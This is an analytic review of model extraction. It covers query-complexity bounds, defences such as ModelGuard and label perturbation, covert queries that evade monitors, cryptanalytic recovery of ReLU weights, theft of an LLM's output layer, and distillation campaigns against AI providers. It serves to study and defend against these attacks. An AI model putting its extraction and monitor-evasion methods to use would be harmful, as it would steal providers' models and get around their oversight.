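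Even a better attack would need some extra queries, because each answer from a freshly drawn classifier carries only limited information about μ. Once the error is small compared with the noise, halving it takes about four times as many queries, however the thief chooses them. If the server always answered with its true model, halving the error would take only about one more query per feature.

But many thieves don't need that precision. An error of 0.1, which means disagreement on about 3% of evenly spread inputs, cost a dollar to reach. A more general argument for "no free lunch" follows from learning-theory bounds that the paper cites. It applies if the thief holds in-distribution data, meaning inputs from the same source as the training data. Suppose the server's answers to such inputs are false at a rate ν. The thief submits a large sample and looks for the model in the class F that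 best fits the answers. The true model disagrees with a share ν of the answers, so with enough queries the best fit disagrees with at most ν + ε of them, and therefore with the true model on at most 2ν + ε of inputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this takes about d(ν + ε)/ε² queries. For the digits with ν = ε = 0.01, that is 12,800 queries, or $1.28.

So a server that is accurate for its customers cannot stop this thief from getting a close copy of the model. However, finding the best fit to noisy labels can take an impractical amount of computing, and the argument fails if the server coordinates its false answers across queries. Even so, I expect any defence of this kind to be much better at protecting exact parameters than at preventing a useful copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues still call data-dependent randomization the most promising direction for defences, and their results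 support that for exact parameters.

### Defences that expect an informed thief

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, excluded random noise from their design because a thief can average it away with enough repeated queries. They worked with image classifiers that return confidence scores, and assumed that the thief knows the defence and tries to reconstruct the original scores.

The stronger of their two methods rounds the scores to stored reference answers. For each label, the server keeps an ordered list of these answers. For each query, it returns the first answer on the list that is close enough to the true scores. If none is close enough, it returns the true scores and adds them to the end of the list. New entries only go at the end, so the same input always gets the same answer. Many different inputs share an answer, and the most likely label never changes.

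On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, the target model was 85.67% accurate, and the best copy of the undefended model was 83.00% accurate. Three older defences lowered the copy's accuracy only to about 82.8% against the strongest attack. *ModelGuard* lowered it to 75.17%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, *ModelGuard* lowered the best copy's accuracy only from 87.9% to 85.4%.

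Returning the label alone did about as well: the best copy reached 75.81% on Caltech256. A thief can always discard the scores, so a defence that never changes the label cannot protect a model better than returning the label alone does. *ModelGuard*'s advantage is that customers who need confidence scores still get usable ones.

### Measuring protection against usefulness

The 2020 paper did not define a good defence. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) do so in a framework called Model Privacy. The *privacy level* of a defence is the expected error of the best available attack on the hardest model in a class, and its *utility loss* is the average distance between the altered answers and the true ones. They compare only defences with the same utility loss and prefer the one with the higher privacy level.

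For linear classifiers, they prove that flipping labels independently with a probability below ½ is essentially equivalent to no defence. With or without the flipping, the thief's error after n random queries shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This agrees with Proposition 1, although a rate leaves out constants like the factor of 34. Shifting the boundary by a fixed amount does much better by their measure, because the thief's error never falls below roughly the utility loss.

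I find this less reassuring than it sounds, because the thief still learns the shifted boundary perfectly. The provider's original model stays secret, but customers are paying for the shifted boundary, so the thief gets the whole service.

Wang and colleagues describe defences that hurt the thief more than the customer. Against a thief who fits polynomials, for example, the server can add errors that make the thief's software choose a curve with too many bends, but the server must know the thief's learning method. The theory also mostly assumes that queries arrive in a single batch, which lets the server plan its errors together. Wang and colleagues leave the best defence against sequential attacks, such as those on halfspaces, as an open problem.

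They also tested a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Without a defence, 1,000 queries gave a copy with 85% accuracy. Perturbing each answer independently hardly hindered the thief. Their defence, Misleading Shift, pushes every answer towards whichever class is most common among the queries, and the resulting copies put nearly every sentence in the same class. But a thief who suspected a constant shift could probably undo much of it by using a few hand-labelled sentences to adjust the copy's decision threshold.

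A provider can also replace the served model instead of editing its answers one by one. It trains the replacement to stay accurate on ordinary inputs while making copies built by simulated thieves perform badly. The provider then doesn't have to guess which queries come from a thief, but the protection depends on how well the simulated thieves represent real ones.

### Watching the queries

A provider can also leave the answers alone and look for suspicious customers. The 2020 attacks would be easy to spot. On all three data sets, Chandrasekaran and colleagues could distinguish the queries of both halfspace algorithms from the training data with a statistical test. They hesitated to recommend blocking such queries, since honest customers sometimes have unusual inputs too.

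A thief can also disguise the queries. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, designed learning algorithms whose queries and answers look like random examples to any observer with realistic computing power. Random examples are not enough to learn the model from, but the learner can extract it from the same answers by using secret information about how it made the queries.

Karchmer turned this into an impossibility result in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). A defence that monitors queries is *complete* if honest customers can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches thieves before they copy it. For models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound. If the defence cannot distinguish a thief's queries from a customer's,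 it has to block both or allow both.

The theorem depends on what customers normally send. The disguise makes queries look like random inputs with independent features, so a service whose customers send only photographs could refuse them as noise. Karchmer extended the method to a wider range of distributions with independent features, but only for models that depend on very few of their input features. Real data usually have strongly related features, so monitors may still be able to detect extraction from models that serve such data.

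Karchmer's theorem also depends on the unproved assumption that *Learning Parity with Noise* (LPN) is hard. The problem is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example is a random string labelled odd or even according to the number of ones in those positions, but some of the labels are wrong. The theorem assumes that this is hard even for algorithms with a great deal of time, though less than exponential. A fast method would remove the theorem's support, but would not by itself provide a sound defence.

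In late November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on lattice-based encryption. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three companion papers support the security of lattice-based systems. The lattice problems behind this encryption resemble LPN, but they use larger numbers with small errors instead of single bits that may be flipped. Neither report mentions any progress on LPN.

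## From small classifiers to neural networks and model weights

Every target so far has been a halfspace, a kernel machine or a decision tree. Each answer splits a halfspace's version space in two, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the effect of a single query too complicated to analyse for a deep neural network. They therefore did not extend their attacks to deep networks and left the problem to future work.

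One difficulty is that different sets of weights can give a network the same output. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes nothing in the output, so a layer of ten neurons has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent arrangements. The candidate weights therefore lie in millions of separate regions, and no single ellipsoid can usefully surround them. Observation 1 still applies, since any query-synthesis learner for networks would also be an attack, but no efficient learner of that kind is known for deep networks.

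Other researchers attempted extraction without guarantees. In *ActiveThief* (2020), a parallel project, Pal and colleagues used standard active-learning rules to choose which items from a large pool of public, unlabelled data to send to the target network. This pool-based approach depends on having a suitable pool.

### How much the attacker's data matter

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that the data matter far more than the rule for choosing queries. In their example, an attacker needs to learn a boundary y = αx only for x between 20 and 80, but doesn't know that this is the relevant range. If the same line continues everywhere, two points from anywhere are enough. If the boundary follows a different line on each side of that range, the attacker must estimate five numbers and needs at least six points. With two different lines on each side,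 the attacker must estimate nine numbers and needs at least ten points.

A halfspace has a single flat boundary, so a query anywhere on it helps locate the rest. But a large neural network can behave very differently on photographs and on random noise, so an attacker may learn nothing useful from a made-up input.

In their main tests, attackers queried the victim model with a random share of its own training data and received full confidence scores. On CIFAR-10, where the victim was 95.54% accurate, copies built with 10% and 50% of the training set reached 79.21% and 92.09% accuracy. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, copies built with the same shares reached 77.85% and 81.94%, compared with the victim's 83.64%.

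Extra queries from other sources mainly helped attackers who had little real data. On CIFAR-10, they improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training set, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it. Shafran and colleagues then modified the victim model to give consistent but false answers to inputs it did not classify with confidence. This reduced or eliminated the benefit of most kinds of extra query.

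They also estimated how often a random image falls within the region that matters, but the estimate depends heavily on the model's confidence settings. They counted an image as inside the region if the model was at least 90% confident about it. For CIFAR-10, 59% of random images met this threshold with the model's normal settings, but only 0.00001% did after they adjusted the model to be less confident.

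An attacker without data seems to save little money by stealing a model. Labelling all of CIFAR-10 commercially would cost about $2,000 to $2,400. The data-free attack they tested, which trains a generator to produce its queries, needs 20 million queries, which would also cost $2,000 at the Amazon price from the 2020 paper.

Their most striking result is that true labels served the attacker about as well as the victim's answers, and training was no slower. They conclude that the victim is merely a labelling service, and perhaps not the cheapest one. But the test made this result nearly certain, because the attackers queried the victim with images from its own training set. A network usually reproduces the labels it was trained on almost perfectly, so the two sets of labels must have been nearly the same. New images would have been a harder test. The economic point still holds for everyday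 photographs, which anyone can label, but Shafran and colleagues accept that it may fail for medical data, where labels require an expert.

The 2020 paper did influence work here. Shafran and colleagues cite it for the similarity between extraction and active learning, and add that the relationship works in both directions: if an attacker could copy a complex network with few queries, a researcher could use the same method to train one with few labels. Yet advanced active learning on CIFAR-10 had improved results by at most 7% when the learner could label 5% of the data. Shafran and colleagues therefore suspect that the most impressive extraction results are due more to the attacker's data than to the attack.

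### A cheaper attack without real data

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reach a more worrying conclusion for providers. They ran 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. For the attacks without real data, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of the kinds of object the classifiers recognised. Earlier label-only attacks of this type had needed between about 1 million and 20 million queries. Their copy reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the target, after 10,000 queries, which would cost $1 at Amazon's price.

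They also compared active learning with random selection from the same generated images. The table shows the copy's accuracy, with random selection before the arrow and active learning after it.

| Queries | Target: SimpleNet | Target: ResNet-34, trained from scratch | Target: ResNet-34, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.2% → 64.6% | 66.1% → 68.3% | 66.8% → 68.0% |
| 5,000 | 71.1% → 70.7% | 69.4% → 72.8% | 72.0% → 69.9% |
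| 10,000 | 73.0% → 76.6% | 73.7% → 78.5% | 70.5% → 75.4% |
| 20,000 | 76.7% → 78.0% | 76.3% → 78.9% | 69.0% → 73.5% |
| 45,000 (all images) | 78.9% | 77.1% | 73.8% |

At 10,000 queries, active learning added between 3.6 and 4.9 points. Against both ResNet targets, 10,000 images chosen this way worked better than all 45,000. With fewer queries the results were mixed, perhaps because the copy was not yet accurate enough to identify informative images. Some of the differences may also be chance, since random selection against the pre-trained target did worse with 20,000 queries than with 5,000.

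This saving is useful but much smaller than the one for halfspaces, where choosing queries replaces 1/ε with log(1/ε). The source of the images made a bigger difference than choosing the queries. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 10,000 random queries gave 73.7% with generated images, 84.8% with similar real images from another public collection and 92.0% with the original training images. With 1,000 original images the result was 82.3%, higher than generated images gave at any query count in the table.

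So the two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Oliynyk and colleagues show that a thief without data no longer needs millions of queries, but their thief still relies on the prior knowledge that Shafran and colleagues consider decisive. That knowledge now comes in models anyone can download. Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous collection of real images, and the copies in the table started as networks already trained on ImageNet, another large photograph collection.

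Defences that altered about 1% of the labels rarely lowered the copy's performance by more than one point. Output perturbation is similarly limited on simpler models.

The copies also learned the task better than they learned to imitate the target. One target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. With 45,000 original images, a pre-trained copy of it was 96.7% accurate, three points better than the target. The copy matched 98.4% of the target's correct answers but only 21.1% of its mistakes. Those queries also could not have revealed the target's weights. A choice between ten labels carries at most 3.3 bits, so 45,000 answers carry less than 150,000 bits, and the target had about 21 million parameters.

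A thief can therefore copy what a model does without learning its weights. In other attacks, the thief calculates the weights from the model's answers, or breaks into the provider's computers and takes the file that contains them.

### Calculating the weights

Cryptographers have worked on calculating the weights of ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes w·x + b and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between a positive output and zero, the whole network is linear and its decision boundary is flat, but the boundary bends where a neuron switches.

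With three inputs, the decision boundary is a surface made of flat pieces that meet at straight creases. Two unrelated creases almost never lie in the same plane, so if two do, a single first-layer neuron probably caused both. The plane then gives that neuron's weights and offset up to scale. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can repeat the procedure on the second, using the first layer's outputs as inputs.

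In a Eurocrypt 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues used this approach to recover nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers, using only the labels it returned. They argued that the work required grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and the depth.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this. The method must find creases for every neuron, but some neurons in trained networks are almost always active. Finding an input that switches one of them off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. The attacker cannot skip such a neuron, because its weights affect every later layer and leaving them out introduces errors that stop the attack.

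Ito and colleagues propose a way around the problem. Their attacker uses creases from the next layer, which are easier to find, to work out the combined effect of the two layers. The copy may have different weights, but its outputs match the original's as long as the neurons that rarely switch stay in their usual state. A thief would hardly notice the rare exceptions, but they matter under the 2020 definition, which requires success on every model in the class.

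These attackers may submit any input and see only labels, as in the 2020 paper. But their techniques come from attacks on block ciphers, so this is parallel work and not an application of active learning. It also concerns plain ReLU networks, which are much simpler than the transformers behind current language models.

For production language models, the best-known result recovers a single layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues exploited the model's last step, which multiplies an internal vector of h numbers by a fixed matrix to give every word in the vocabulary a score. The vocabulary may have 50,000 or more entries, but every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns of that matrix. An attacker who collects more than h lists can find h by counting how many are linearly independent, and can then recover the matrix up to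 an unknown change of coordinates.

For less than $20, they recovered this matrix for two small OpenAI models and found that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's matrix would cost less than $2,000. The attack did not reveal the remaining layers. Like the equation solving of 2016, it needs numerical scores and relies on linear algebra. OpenAI and Google restricted their services in response to the attack.

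### Distillation of language models

The thefts that now worry AI companies involve distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Lawfare treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms, but the 2020 paper's definition fits these thefts poorly because it requires the copy to be close to the original. A company that distils a rival's model wants its own model to write better code, and doesn't care whether the two give the same answers. There is no error ε to measure, so the theorems about query counts do not apply.

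Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and information from partners, but it did not publish those records.

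The US government soon took up the issue. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a White House warning, and Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The agencies allege that the six companies took billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

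The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the advisory's sharpest line.

Some of the advisory's details are wrong or badly worded. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. These problems don't refute the broader accusation, which several American companies have made based on their own records. But a count of exchanges cannot show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from them, so the claim about the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy needs other evidence.

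### Hiding the reasoning

Much of the effort on both sides now concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated September 30, 2026, describes an attempt to extract this reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users. The operators began in early July and worked through their interactions with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

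Full reasoning is valuable training material. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained copies on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. A copy trained on the full text scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had reduced the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic restricted access to its models' reasoning and also trained classifiers to block attempts to extract it. On its newer models, it stopped new accounts from editing the conversation around a piece of reasoning, and some honest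 developers had to adapt.

许 adds that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. 许 also says that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and gave up meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens. A provider has an awkward incentive because the distiller is also a paying customer.

The 90 to 99% figure measures only the harvested text that Anthropic can detect, not how much worse the copies have become. In Anthropic's experiment, replacing the full reasoning with summaries lowered the copy's score by less than nine points. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the copier trains the model further.

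The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. This is output perturbation again, but aimed at particular accounts, so most customers would keep getting accurate answers. The risk is that honest customers whom a provider suspects by mistake may rely on quietly worsened answers, whereas they could complain about a blocked request or rephrase it.

### Theft of the weight files

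None of these campaigns gave the distillers Claude's or GPT's weights, which a thief could get only by reaching the files. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Most of the attacks target computers, passwords, suppliers, buildings or staff, and few rely on querying the model.

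A rough calculation supports that emphasis. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so its weights take up a terabyte. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account produced 1,000 tokens of about four bytes each, the text would total 64 gigabytes. Even if every byte of text revealed a full byte of the weights, the thief would have less than 7% of them. Someone with access to the weights file could copy all of it over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours.
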